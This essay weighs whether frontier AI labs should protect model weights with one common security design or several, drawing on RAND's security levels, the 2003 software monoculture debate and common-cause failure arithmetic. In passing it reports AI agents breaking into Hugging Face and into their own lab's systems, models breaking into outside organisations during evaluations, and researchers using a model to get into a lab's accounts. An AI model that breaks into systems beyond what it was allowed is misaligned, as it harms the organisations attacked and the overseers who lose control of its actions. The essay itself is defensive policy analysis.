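# One Security Design or Many: Monoculture and Diversity in the Defences of AI Labs

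## What it means to compare one security design with many

Frontier labs are the few companies and projects, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop the most capable AI models of their time. Each protects its models with a security design, which is the combination of architecture, software, hardware, configuration, staff rules and suppliers that an intruder has to get past. It is an open question in AI security whether the models would be safer behind one carefully built design used by every lab or behind several different ones. The same question is much older in computer security generally.

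In computer security, a monoculture exists when many systems use the same design and so share its weaknesses. Diversity is the use of designs or components different enough that one weakness does not defeat them all. The test is whether systems share a weakness, because labels can mislead. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes target-specific vulnerabilities, which an attacker finds in one particular network, from ubiquitous ones, which are in software so common that the next target probably runs it too. One of its ubiquitous examples is the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Two labs could hire different architects, buy different machines and still both rely on OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic, in which RAND counts 21 reported high-severity flaws over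 nine years. To an attacker with the right OpenSSL flaw, the two labs would have the same design in that part of their defences.

### What a lab protects, and from whom

Most of the attention goes to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them is expensive (RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now), while running them costs a fraction of a cent per thousand words or so. A thief who copies the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model, and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which helps the defender, because a lab can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers.

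*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, deals with research secrets, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, advances of this kind halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in a short conversation, and they are spread across code, chat channels and people's heads, so no lab can secure them all in one place. A thief can use a stolen weight file immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build any.

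Labs must also keep control over their running systems. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to secure AI systems against malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. The threat can come from a lab's own AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets.

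Human adversaries range from hobbyists to intelligence services, with employees somewhere in between. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room, as CBS News reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The case is an allegation, and OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. In January 2026, a federal jury found a former Google employee guilty of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The same article describes how three researchers from a security firm used a model made by Anthropic to get into OpenAI employees' accounts and, from there,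 into its main code repository, which OpenAI says does not hold model weights.

None of these cases is a known theft of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the best of their time. The lack of documented thefts offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

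### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly rate how well a lab protects its weights on the scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and government specialists, and compiled 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, then defined a security level to match each class. The budgets and headcounts below come from those definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

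| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No number set |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | No number set |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access | Two |
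| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | Eight |

The levels are cumulative. SL1 is ordinary good practice, namely multifactor login and the protection of a reputable cloud provider. SL2 confines the weights to servers and puts the encryption keys in a managed system. At SL3 the lab must assume that the attacker may already be inside, so it gives fewer people access, lets them reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and sweeps the premises for unauthorised devices. SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At SL5, weights not in production use sit on a network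 with no connection to the outside world.

RAND's wording gets more cautious at the higher security levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by the attackers assigned to its level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations assigned to its own. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. The upper levels are therefore closer to informed estimates than to professional consensus.

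Each RAND security level describes a result. RAND lists benchmark measures for each level, but allows that a lab may reach similar goals by a somewhat different route. Two labs at SL3 could share few weaknesses or nearly all of them, and an outsider could not tell which from the level alone.

### How many projects, and how many designs

Arguments about centralising AI development tend to conflate the number of projects that hold a frontier model with the number of security designs that protect those models. Merging five labs reduces the number of places where a thief could find a model, whereas giving them all the same security design keeps the five places and only makes their defences more alike. Either number can be one or several, so there are four cases.

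- **One project, one design.** A single national project could keep its model behind one government-built system. No such project exists in the West, though Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the idea.
- **One project, different designs in layers.** RAND's SL5 benchmark comes close, because it asks a single organisation for eight independent security layers. To be independent in any useful sense, the layers have to differ enough that the flaw which opens one does not open the next.
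- **Many labs, one common design.** The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, points some way in this direction. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* it describes its work with lab decision-makers, data centre operators and chip providers on a shared roadmap and technical standard for US labs, and a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* already exists. A standard does not have to produce identical systems, but labs that implement it with the same products would end up with them.
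- **Many labs, their own designs.** This is roughly the present arrangement. RAND notes that organisations develop their own threat models, strategies and systems, and thinks they are right to, since much of what they know about their own weak points they cannot responsibly share.

Real labs fall between these cases, because even those that design their own security buy many of the same parts. The grid still helps in assessing arguments about merging labs. Whether one project is easier to guard than five is a separate question from whether their defences share a design. A merged project could also avoid monoculture by building its layers differently from one another, in which case the risk of monoculture would be no reason to oppose the merger.

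### Three outcomes

"Safer" also needs a definition, with separate names for three outcomes, because a change in design can make one kind of disaster rarer and another more common.

The first outcome is that somebody steals the weights of at least one lab within some period. If there are *n* labs and *R*ᵢ is the event that somebody steals lab *i*'s weights in that period, this outcome is *R*₁ or *R*₂ or … or *R*ₙ. A theft from the weakest lab alone is enough to produce it.

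The next outcome is the compromise of every lab at once. If *C*ᵢ means that the attacker has broken into lab *i*, this outcome is *C*₁ and *C*₂ and … and *C*ₙ, with the attacker inside all the labs over the same period. A single lab that holds out prevents it. Adding a lab while nothing else changes cannot make the first outcome less likely or this one more likely. Two people judging the same proposal by different outcomes can therefore both calculate correctly and disagree about whether it helps.

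The last is that no lab can run its models or carry on its work. Theft need not cause this, since a careful thief would much rather leave the lab working and unaware. Labs can also be shut down without any theft. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that RAND estimates cost more than $10 billion in total, wiped data, and a faulty update to shared software can stop many organisations without an attacker.

RAND's levels cover only the confidentiality of weights, and RAND explicitly leaves the integrity and availability of models to others. Some of its measures improve one outcome at the expense of another. At SL5, for example, a lab is supposed to refuse to connect an outside device to the isolated network even when engineers need it to fix a critical fault in production. That is sensible if theft is the worst possible outcome, but much less so if keeping the lab running matters as much.

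### Why one stolen copy may be enough

The harm from stolen model weights depends more on the best model stolen than on the number of thefts, because one stolen copy can become any number of copies. If five labs have models of about equal ability and one set of weights gets out, stealing the other four adds little to what a criminal can do. With most other valuables, robbing five vaults does about five times the damage of robbing one. Someone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists this danger alongside the loss of what could be years of technological advantage. RAND similarly notes that once developers deliberately publish a model, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies.

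On that view the first outcome is nearly the whole problem, and a design that prevents five simultaneous thefts but allows one has not achieved much. But the view assumes that the labs' models are similarly capable. If they differ a good deal, it matters very much which lab the thief robs, and the loss of the third-best model may leave the leader's advantage intact. The view also fits research secrets less well than weights, because each lab has tricks that the others lack, and a state able to use them could plausibly gain from every additional break-in.

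Labs that still control their models may also be needed for defence, to find flaws and respond if someone uses a stolen model to attack other computer systems. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. The letter opposed a ban on models with freely published weights, but its argument also applies here. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, it turned to such open-weight models because the safeguards on advanced closed models mistook its work for an attack and blocked it. A surviving lab therefore helps only if defenders can use its models. If they can, losing all five labs is far worse than losing one, and the second and third outcomes matter again.

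### The disagreement

People who favour a common design argue that few engineers know how to hold off a leading intelligence service and that several of the measures SL5 requires still have to be developed. It seems wasteful to them for every lab to attempt this separately, especially when one team's idiosyncratic judgement could expose far more than its own company. People who favour different designs argue that a capable state will spend heavily on a flaw that works everywhere, and that reusing it may cost very little, so a design common to all the labs would be an exceptionally attractive target. Each side can accept the other's points. They disagree about how much better a common design would be than what the labs manage alone, how often designs that look different share a flaw, and whether it matters more to prevent the first theft or to keep at least one lab secure.

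## The monoculture argument in computer security and its critics

The case for different designs became famous as an attack on Microsoft. In September 2003 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had been warning regulators about software monopolies since the 1990s, published *CyberInsecurity*, a paper by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). It argued that so many of the world's computers ran Windows that a single attack could cripple the services that depend on them. Two years later, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer wrote that he and his co-authors had only brought known ideas together, and that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest had probably introduced the word "monoculture" to computing in 1997. *CyberInsecurity* is about desktop computers and the worms of its day, but most of its reasoning, and most of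 the criticism of it, applies to any group of systems that might share a design.

### The argument of 2003

Geer and colleagues start from the fact that identical machines share flaws. A remote attack sends messages that exploit a mistake in the target's software, so messages that work against one copy of Windows should work against every copy with the same mistake. In 2002 Windows accounted for 94 percent of American sales of consumer client software, the kind that runs on personal machines. Patches did not solve the problem quickly, because Microsoft released one about every six days, ordinary users could not keep up, and operators of critical systems hesitated to install anything that might break them. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch against it was six months old.

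The next step in the argument concerns worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without anyone directing them. A worm has to carry its methods of attack with it, so those methods would often fail if the computers around it varied. On a network of Windows machines, the next target almost certainly has the same flaws as the last. The Nimda worm carried five methods and needed only one to work. Each captured computer then attacks others. In *Monoculture* (2003), a magazine exchange with Aucsmith, an opponent of the paper, Geer calls this cascade failure and compares it to a forest fire.

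Spare equipment is little help against a cascade. Redundancy protects against random faults because whatever stops the main generator usually doesn't affect the backup. But a spare computer with the same software has the same flaw, so an attack that can reach both will compromise both. Geer and colleagues argued that the remaining defence is to spread the risk over several kinds of device and operating system, as a farmer grows more than one crop, so that any one attack compromises only some of the computers. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer its office programs on rival systems, because customers could not easily switch otherwise.

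Later evidence suggests that a limit of half may be too high. Geer cited simulations by Sean Gorman at George Mason University in which the danger rose sharply once a single platform reached 43 percent of the communicating computers.

### The exception for targets worth guarding

Geer and colleagues described two ways an attack could threaten a whole society. It could spread uncontrollably from machine to machine, or it could hit something unique and indispensable, such as a military computer, air traffic control or the emergency call system. They recommended diversity only against uncontrolled spread. For the unique targets, they recommended finding the few systems that matter most and concentrating protection on them. This would take enough people and training, "a tall order to be sure", but they believed that advanced societies had largely made the investment already.

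Geer's examples in *Monoculture* are the approach radars at a Washington airport, the Fedwire payment system and the GPS satellites. He writes that their operators need layered defences and replication, and that whether they get them depends on how much money the authorities will spend. His main subject, however, is the ordinary machines at the edge of the network, whose owners are not security experts and should not have to be.

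A frontier lab is much more like Fedwire than like a home computer. There are only a few such labs, everyone knows which they are, and they can hire specialists. So *CyberInsecurity*, the best-known argument for diversity, does not directly cover them, and citing it to show that AI labs should have different defences goes beyond what it claims. But the paper's exception for systems like Fedwire does not support a common design either. It recommends guarding each unique target heavily, and five labs with identical defences would no longer be unique in the respect that matters here. The paper's optimism is also hard to extend to AI, given RAND's judgement in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

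### What the critics objected to

In 2010 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, one of the 2003 paper's seven authors, found three flaws in its argument. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* was his half of an exchange with Marcus Ranum, a security specialist who had rejected the paper from the start. Schneier still thought monocultures were dangerous, but he had come to doubt that diversity was the best use of the available effort.

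Schneier's first objection is that computers running the same software still differ in their networks, firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. The Storm worm affected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or about 1 percent at most. Schneier credits Ranum with making this objection in 2003. Ranum (2005), in the mailing-list post *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, more bluntly called the whole idea of a software monoculture "ridiculous". Geer's answer to the objection, according to notes that the blogger chd (2004) took at one of his talks, was that Ranum puts too much faith in the diversity of Windows software.

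The Storm figures support Ranum's argument about worms, since they show that machines sharing an operating system do not all become infected. But the figures do not show how many computers had the flaws that Storm used. Some may have escaped only because the worm never reached them, and others because defenders had time to send out patches and new antivirus signatures. A low infection rate also would not deter an attacker who wants one particular computer.

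The next objection is cost, since running two operating systems takes more expertise and money than running one, though less than twice as much. Schneier thinks that a single system locked down by experts is far safer than two systems run by less expert administrators. Ranum likewise says in his post that administration costs rise sharply as systems become more varied. Dave Aucsmith, Geer's opponent in *Monoculture*, points out that airlines standardise on a few types of aircraft even though a design defect could then ground the whole fleet.

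Advocates of diversity generally accept that it has drawbacks. Geer's 2005 article described a choice between embracing monoculture, because it allows consistent management of risk, and avoiding it to survive. The airline comparison is less reassuring for AI labs than for office computers, because a lab cannot recover stolen weights in any useful sense, whereas an airline can repair a grounded fleet and fly it again.

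Schneier's remaining objection is that the available diversity is too small to matter. The Irish planted one variety of potato and lost it to a single rot in the 1840s, while South American farmers grew hundreds. A company that buys two operating systems, or routers from three suppliers, is still much closer to one variety than to hundreds. The networking specialist Scott Bradner (2004) had already calculated that with ten unrelated operating systems, a flaw in one would put about a tenth of an organisation at risk. But he thought it next to impossible to find more than three, and called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". The comparison with biology, on which Geer relied heavily, is part of the problem. In CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, a report on a 2004 debate between Geer and Microsoft's Scott Charney, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten granted the metaphor only "some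 power".

Schneier also argues that two varieties are little better than one, and that a diverse network may even be worse, because it is about as secure as its weakest component. These claims use two different measures of security. Two varieties are much better than one if the aim is to have some machines left after an attack, since half may survive. But his objection is right if a break-in anywhere opens the whole network, because a second variety adds a second set of flaws.

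*Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons*, a 2010 post on the security blog Securosis, summarised Ranum's half of the exchange, including his observation that hackers had been breaking into systems every week for fifteen years while the internet carried on. The blogger credited this to disaster recovery, since companies are much better at restoring systems than at protecting them. A reader replied that most intruders want to use or rob systems, not destroy them. He thought that a mixture of platforms arguably gives someone stealing data more places to look for a weakness, and that the risks of monoculture may return only in a war, when the aim is destruction.

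### Felten's monoculture penalty

*Monoculture* (2004), a post on Felten's blog Freedom to Tinker, treats monoculture as an economic problem. Popular products suffer more attacks than rare ones, both because they are attractive targets and because an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it reaches run the same product. Felten calls this extra risk the monoculture penalty. Customers who understand it have a reason to buy something less popular, but they also want to exchange files with everyone else, which makes the popular product worth more. That convenience may outweigh the risk, in which case a monoculture would be efficient.

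He gives three reasons why the market might still get it wrong. A monoculture is often a monopoly, and monopolists behave less efficiently than competing firms. There may also be ways to keep compatibility without the shared risk, which researchers were still working out. The most important reason is an externality, meaning harm that a decision causes to other people. Whoever adopts the popular product accepts a penalty and raises it for everybody who already uses the product. Adopters have no incentive to count that harm, and existing users have no practical way to pay them to choose differently, so customers will be too eager to choose what everyone else has.

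Much the same could happen with labs. A lab that adopts its rivals' security design makes a flaw in that design more valuable to a thief, which puts the rivals at greater risk too. Left to themselves, the labs might converge further than is good for them as a group. A shared design is an attractive target even if only five labs use it, but rapid infection hardly matters among so few companies. The benefits also differ, because labs have little need for their vaults to be compatible with one another. Instead, a common design would give them all the work of a few very good engineers. Each lab that joins could also help pay for finding the design's flaws, which would benefit the others.

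### Configuration, technology and trust attacks

The most useful correction to the 2003 argument came from the US Air Force, which was planning to buy desktop computers that all ran virtually the same versions of the same software and asked whether this was dangerous. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not to be confused with Schneier), computer scientists at Cornell University, reported on an October 2007 workshop whose 18 speakers included people from Microsoft, Google and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) divides attacks into three classes according to whose mistake lets the attacker in.

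A monoculture helps against configuration attacks, which exploit wrong settings that an administrator or a user is responsible for. Settings are hard to get right, so it makes sense to have experts work out one configuration, lock it and put it on every machine. If every machine is different, somebody has to configure each one correctly, and a mistake somewhere is very likely. The participants believed that configuration attacks were the easiest and probably the most common. The report says they had no data on this and suggests that the NSA could check.

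Technology attacks use a flaw that the builder introduced into the software itself. Here the 2003 paper is right that a monoculture makes matters worse, because any large program has many flaws and every machine has the same ones. A nation-state is unlikely to bother with a subtle attack while an obvious one still works, so once a defender has eliminated the bad settings, attackers will move on to flaws in the software. The attacks defenders see today are therefore a poor guide to those they will see once their defences improve. CERIAS, the security research centre at Purdue University, had the same worry about the US government's common desktop. It judged the desktop easier to maintain from day to day but probably more vulnerable to zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of them or has fixed them.

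Trust attacks exploit a mistaken assumption that some person or machine is reliable, and the network's designer is responsible. Organisations often group their computers into enclaves, inside which machines trust one another more than they trust outsiders. An attacker who captures any machine in the enclave can use that trust to reach the others. Diversity makes such attacks easier. If all the machines are alike, the attacker must find a flaw in the one approved system, but if there are ten kinds, a flaw in any of them is enough.

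Geer's 2005 article calculates how small a chance of infecting each machine such an attacker needs to get into a company. Let *x* be the chance that any one machine is infected over some period, and *y* the number of machines in the company. If the infections are independent, the chance that no machine is infected is (1 − *x*)ʸ, and the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − (1 − *x*)ʸ. For 5,000 machines, the chance of at least one infection reaches one half when *x* is only about 1 in 7,200. Geer assumes that an infection which enters the company will then spread inside it. Preventing that spread is most of the defence against trust attacks. Schneider recommends redesigning the network so that each person and program has only the access it needs, and warns that such a defence can't simply be added afterwards.

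The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktop, add automatic variation between the copies and rebuild its enclaves. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, made the same case to a wider audience and said that the conventional fear of monocultures oversimplifies and misleads. The endorsement is conditional, because the 2008 report calls the risk serious if the Air Force standardises without taking the other two steps. The report also notes that nobody had a principled way to measure how diverse a set of systems is.

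### Artificial diversity

The automatic variation in that advice is artificial diversity, random differences between copies of one program that don't change its behaviour. Geer lost his job at a consulting company after the 2003 paper came out. In March 2006, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would include artificial diversity, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The best-known form, address-space randomisation, has since become standard in operating systems.

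A running program keeps its instructions and data at numbered addresses in memory. In a typical attack, the attacker finds a place where the program accepts more data than it has reserved room for. The excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address from which the program will take its next instructions. The attacker replaces this address with that of code useful to him, and the program continues from there under his control. To do this, he has to know where the useful code is. If every copy of the program has the same layout, he can look up the address in his own copy and use it everywhere. Address-space randomisation shuffles the layout, so the address he found is probably wrong on the victim's machine. The program then jumps to the wrong place and usually crashes within two to four instructions, according to a speaker at the workshop.

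This answers much of Schneier's complaint about cost and number. The administrator still manages one product with one set of settings, while an attacker faces many slightly different copies. Other methods scramble a program's instruction codes or the way it stores values, for much the same reason.

Randomisation gives only probabilistic protection, and it is much weaker against a persistent attacker than against a spreading worm. Suppose the program can have any of 256 layouts, all equally likely, so that one attempt succeeds with probability 1/256. A worm that tries a million machines once each will capture about 3,900 and crash most of the rest, instead of capturing them all. An attacker who wants one particular machine will need 256 attempts on average if it restarts with a new layout after every crash and he can keep trying. More layouts would make this harder, and a defender who notices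 dozens of strange crashes may stop him first.

Attackers can also get around randomisation. It works only if the layout stays secret and the random numbers are hard to predict, and the record that a computer saves after a crash may reveal the layout. The method did not handle interpreted languages, in which another program carries out the instructions one at a time, and Vista randomised the operating system but not the applications that ran on it. Attackers had already defeated several kinds of artificial diversity by the time of the workshop. Randomisation also cannot help when the mistake is in what the program is supposed to do. If a file server is designed to send a file to anyone who asks in the right format, every randomised copy will do so. The same applies to standards such as the common protocols of the web, which Schneider treats as a monoculture of their own.

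Even when the defence succeeds, it turns an intrusion into a crash. That was a drawback for the Air Force, which needs its computers to keep running in combat. A lab whose worst fear is the theft of its weights is much better off with an hour's outage than a successful theft. The outage is harder to accept if an attacker can bring down every lab at once by repeatedly crashing the same program.

### From millions of desktops to a few labs

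A configuration attack on a lab could succeed because an engineer copied a model's weights to a storage folder for a test and left the folder open to every employee. A good common design would close such folders by default and search for open ones, and the weakest lab would gain most from it. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations of 2026, during which its models broke into three outside organisations, also belong in this class. But the workshop noted that users change a machine's configuration whenever they download software, and that forbidding downloads could seriously limit the machine's usefulness. This seems likely to be a bigger problem for AI researchers than for most office staff. A fixed configuration would suit the servers that hold finished weights much better than the network on which people do experiments.

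A technology attack might use a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual ones. Such a flaw might let an attacker who controls one virtual server read the weights from the memory of its neighbour. If all five labs keep their weights behind the same hypervisor, the attacker can use what he learned at one lab at the other four. The workshop warned the Air Force about this kind of software because whoever captures it controls every server it hosts.

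Security researchers' entry into OpenAI's main code repository through employees' accounts is a real example of a trust attack. The repository presumably gave them the same access as the employees, and a different brand of repository would have done the same. The workshop's warning that diversity helps such attackers applies within a lab, but not in the same way between labs, because competitors have little reason to let their machines trust each other. Somebody inside one lab gets no automatic access to another unless both trust the same contractor or supplier.

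These examples show that some premises of the 2003 argument apply to AI better than others. The first, that identical systems share flaws, still holds and is stronger for AI labs. Schneier replied to it that identical software runs in different surroundings, with different firewalls, settings and patches. But a security design consists of those surroundings. If every lab adopted the same complete design, the labs would lose the differences that protected most computers from Storm. His objection still applies to a partial monoculture, in which labs share an operating system but arrange everything else for themselves.

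The premise about worms does not apply to AI labs in its original form. A worm needs uniform targets because it cannot adapt to different systems, while an intelligence service targeting five labs can study each of them for a year. Variety slows such an attacker and raises his expenses but does not make him give up. Securosis mentions Stuxnet, which reached industrial control software, as evidence that obscure programs are not safe from somebody who wants to break them. Gorman's threshold of 43 percent also has little meaning here, because it comes from simulations of many communicating computers, and with five labs any two that share a design already make up 40 percent. The distinction between worms and intruders may be weakening now that AI agents can carry out break-ins, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. An automated attacker that can examine each machine and adjust its methods would get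 around some of the protection that variety used to give.

Redundancy does not protect against a flaw that every copy shares, and it increases the risk of theft. A second data centre with the same software may keep a lab running after a fire, but if it holds another copy of the weights, it gives a thief another place to steal them.

The monoculture argument concludes that one should diversify. Geer illustrates this well in *The Evolution of Security*, a 2007 acmqueue essay about what computer security can learn from nature. Although every mating flight puts the colony at risk, a honeybee queen mates with about twelve males on average, so her workers are a mixture of half-sisters. Geer describes an experiment that compared such colonies with colonies whose queens had mated once. Both kinds were equally likely to become infected, but in the mixed colonies more workers survived and the results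 varied less from one colony to another.

Geer considers this a success because a colony can survive the loss of some workers. Among AI labs, diversity of this kind would help keep at least one lab secure and working after an attack, but in the bees it did nothing to prevent the first infection. Geer also observes that identical systems need a flawless protective coating, while systems that differ can be imperfect because of the law of large numbers. That reasoning applies less well to AI labs, since five labs are too few to rely on that law.

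The workshop's prediction about how attackers adapt suggests that the value of a common design also depends on the attacker. Criminals and opportunists exploit simple mistakes, such as a folder left open, so one expert configuration at every lab should stop many of them. The most capable states can wait for a flaw in the software, which would be almost the only weakness left under a common configuration. A common design is most dangerous when the attacker is one of these states, unless it is so much better than the labs' own designs that such flaws become very rare. Its designers would also have to assume that somebody will eventually find a flaw, and limit what an attacker can reach through it.

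## How correlation changes the odds of one theft and of total failure

Whether a common design is good enough to justify its risks depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose that each of five labs has a 10 percent chance of having its weights stolen over some period. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 41 percent, and the chance that all five labs lose their weights is 1 in 100,000. If every lab uses the same design and they all fail together, both chances are 10 percent. A short model gives the odds for cases between these two and shows how bad the theft of every lab's weights would have to be for different designs to be worth the additional thefts.

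### A model from nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a 1 percent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing, both pumps will fail one time in 10,000. But the pumps may share a design mistake, or the same mechanic may have reassembled both incorrectly. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single flaw or event defeats several systems at once, and such failures can easily be the main reason backups fail.

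The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes several ways to calculate this risk. The simplest, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed fraction β of each component's risk of failure comes from causes that all the components share, and that such a cause always makes them all fail. If β is 10 percent, the two pumps will fail together slightly more than once in 1,000 times, about eleven times as often as if they failed independently.

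The guide also distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling mechanism that spreads it to several components, such as shared equipment, a shared room or the same maintenance crew. If a flaw in a hypervisor lets a thief into five labs, the flaw is the root cause, and the coupling mechanism is that all five use the same hypervisor. Giving each lab a different hypervisor removes the coupling, but each one may contain as many flaws as the shared one did.

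For labs, the model works as follows. Over some period, a common cause defeats all *n* labs with probability *c*. If no common cause occurs, each lab fails on its own with probability *q*. A lab can therefore fail in either of two ways, and its total risk *p* is

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

For every lab to escape, the common cause must not occur and all *n* labs must then hold out separately. The chance that at least one fails is whatever remains:

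P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

All the labs fail if the common cause occurs, or if it does not and they happen to fail separately in the same period:

P(all) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

In the beta-factor model, *c* is β times *p*. "Failure" here means that a thief obtains the weights. The same formulas apply to labs being shut down, but with different numbers.

### Five labs with the same risk

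The table applies the formulas to five labs, each with a total risk of 10 percent in every row. Only the share of that risk that the labs have in common changes.

| Share of each lab's risk that is common | *c* | *q* | At least one lab fails | All five fail | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 41% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| Half | 5% | 5.3% | 27.5% | 5% | 0.5 |
| All | 10% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |

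In the middle row, the common cause has a 95 percent chance of not occurring. If it does not occur, each lab has about a 94.7 percent chance of avoiding failure, so the probability that all five do is 0.95 × 0.947⁵, or 72.5 percent. The probability of at least one failure is therefore 27.5 percent.

Correlation concentrates thefts in fewer periods without changing their average number. Over 1,000 such periods, five independent labs would suffer about 500 thefts, spread over about 410 periods. Exactly one lab would suffer a theft in 328 of those periods, and exactly two would in 73. Five labs with a fully common design would also suffer about 500 thefts, but all of them would fall in 100 periods, with five thefts in each, and the other 900 periods would have none.

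A little correlation raises the chance of total failure far more, in proportion, than it changes the chance of at least one theft. If only 1 percent of each lab's risk is common, the chance of at least one theft falls slightly, from 41.0 to 40.7 percent, while the chance of losing all five rises a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1 percent. Five separate thefts in the same period are so unlikely that almost all the chance of total failure comes from *c*, even when *c* is small. Anyone who uses different designs to guard against total failure therefore needs to know how independent those designs are, and separately built systems often share more than their builders intended.

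### Why the same average can be better or worse

If every theft is equally harmful, there is no reason to prefer any row of the table, because the average number of thefts is the same in all three. If the first theft does most of the damage, it is better for all five to happen together, since the other four then add little harm. If each theft does more harm than the one before, it is better to spread them out.

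Most of the economic research on correlated computer failures assumes that bigger losses are disproportionately bad, or at least that people dislike risk. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, model a network that can run one program on all its machines or divide them between two. If attackers launch ten attacks a year against each program, and two of the ten exploit a flaw that both programs share, a uniform network faces ten attacks a year that can reach every machine. A network divided equally faces eighteen, of which sixteen can reach half the machines and two can reach all of them. Dividing the network makes attacks more frequent and total failures rarer, but the average damage stays the same, because sixteen attacks on half the machines do as much damage as eight on all of them.

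Chen and colleagues prove that the more flaws the two programs share, the more closely their failures are correlated. They also prove that, if attackers target the programs at comparable rates, the mixed network's losses are better by second-order stochastic dominance. Roughly, this means that anyone who dislikes losses and prefers a steady moderate loss to a gamble between a small and a large one should choose the mixture. The condition about attack rates matters because, if attackers rarely target one of the programs, a company may do better to run only that one.

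This result supports different designs if the main concern is how many labs are working. But somebody might think that one theft is nearly as bad as five, because a thief with one frontier model has most of what he wants. That person ought to prefer a shared design, since a 10 percent chance of losing everything is better than a 41 percent chance of losing almost as much.

*On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* makes a stronger claim for diversity. Diversification in insurance or investment normally leaves the expected loss unchanged, so it appeals only to people who dislike risk. The paper argues that diverse software also lowers the expected loss, because repairs take longer when many machines fail together. This seems a good argument for diversity as a protection against shutdowns at AI labs. If five labs stop on the same morning for the same reason, they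 will all want help from the same few specialists, and some will have to wait. The argument applies much less to theft, because repairs can't undo it.

### How bad the loss of every lab would have to be

A simple scale of harm makes the choice definite. Let the compromise of at least one lab cost 1 unit, and let the compromise of all of them add a further *B*. Thefts from two, three or four labs still cost 1, which assumes that the additional copies are nearly worthless to a thief until he has robbed every lab. The expected cost is then

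P(at least one) + *B* × P(all).

The expected harm is 0.4095 + 0.00001*B* with independent designs and 0.1 + 0.1*B* with a fully common design of the same quality. The two are equal when *B* is about 3.1. Since theft from all five labs causes 1 + *B* units of harm in total, independent designs are better only if it is more than about four times as bad as theft from one.

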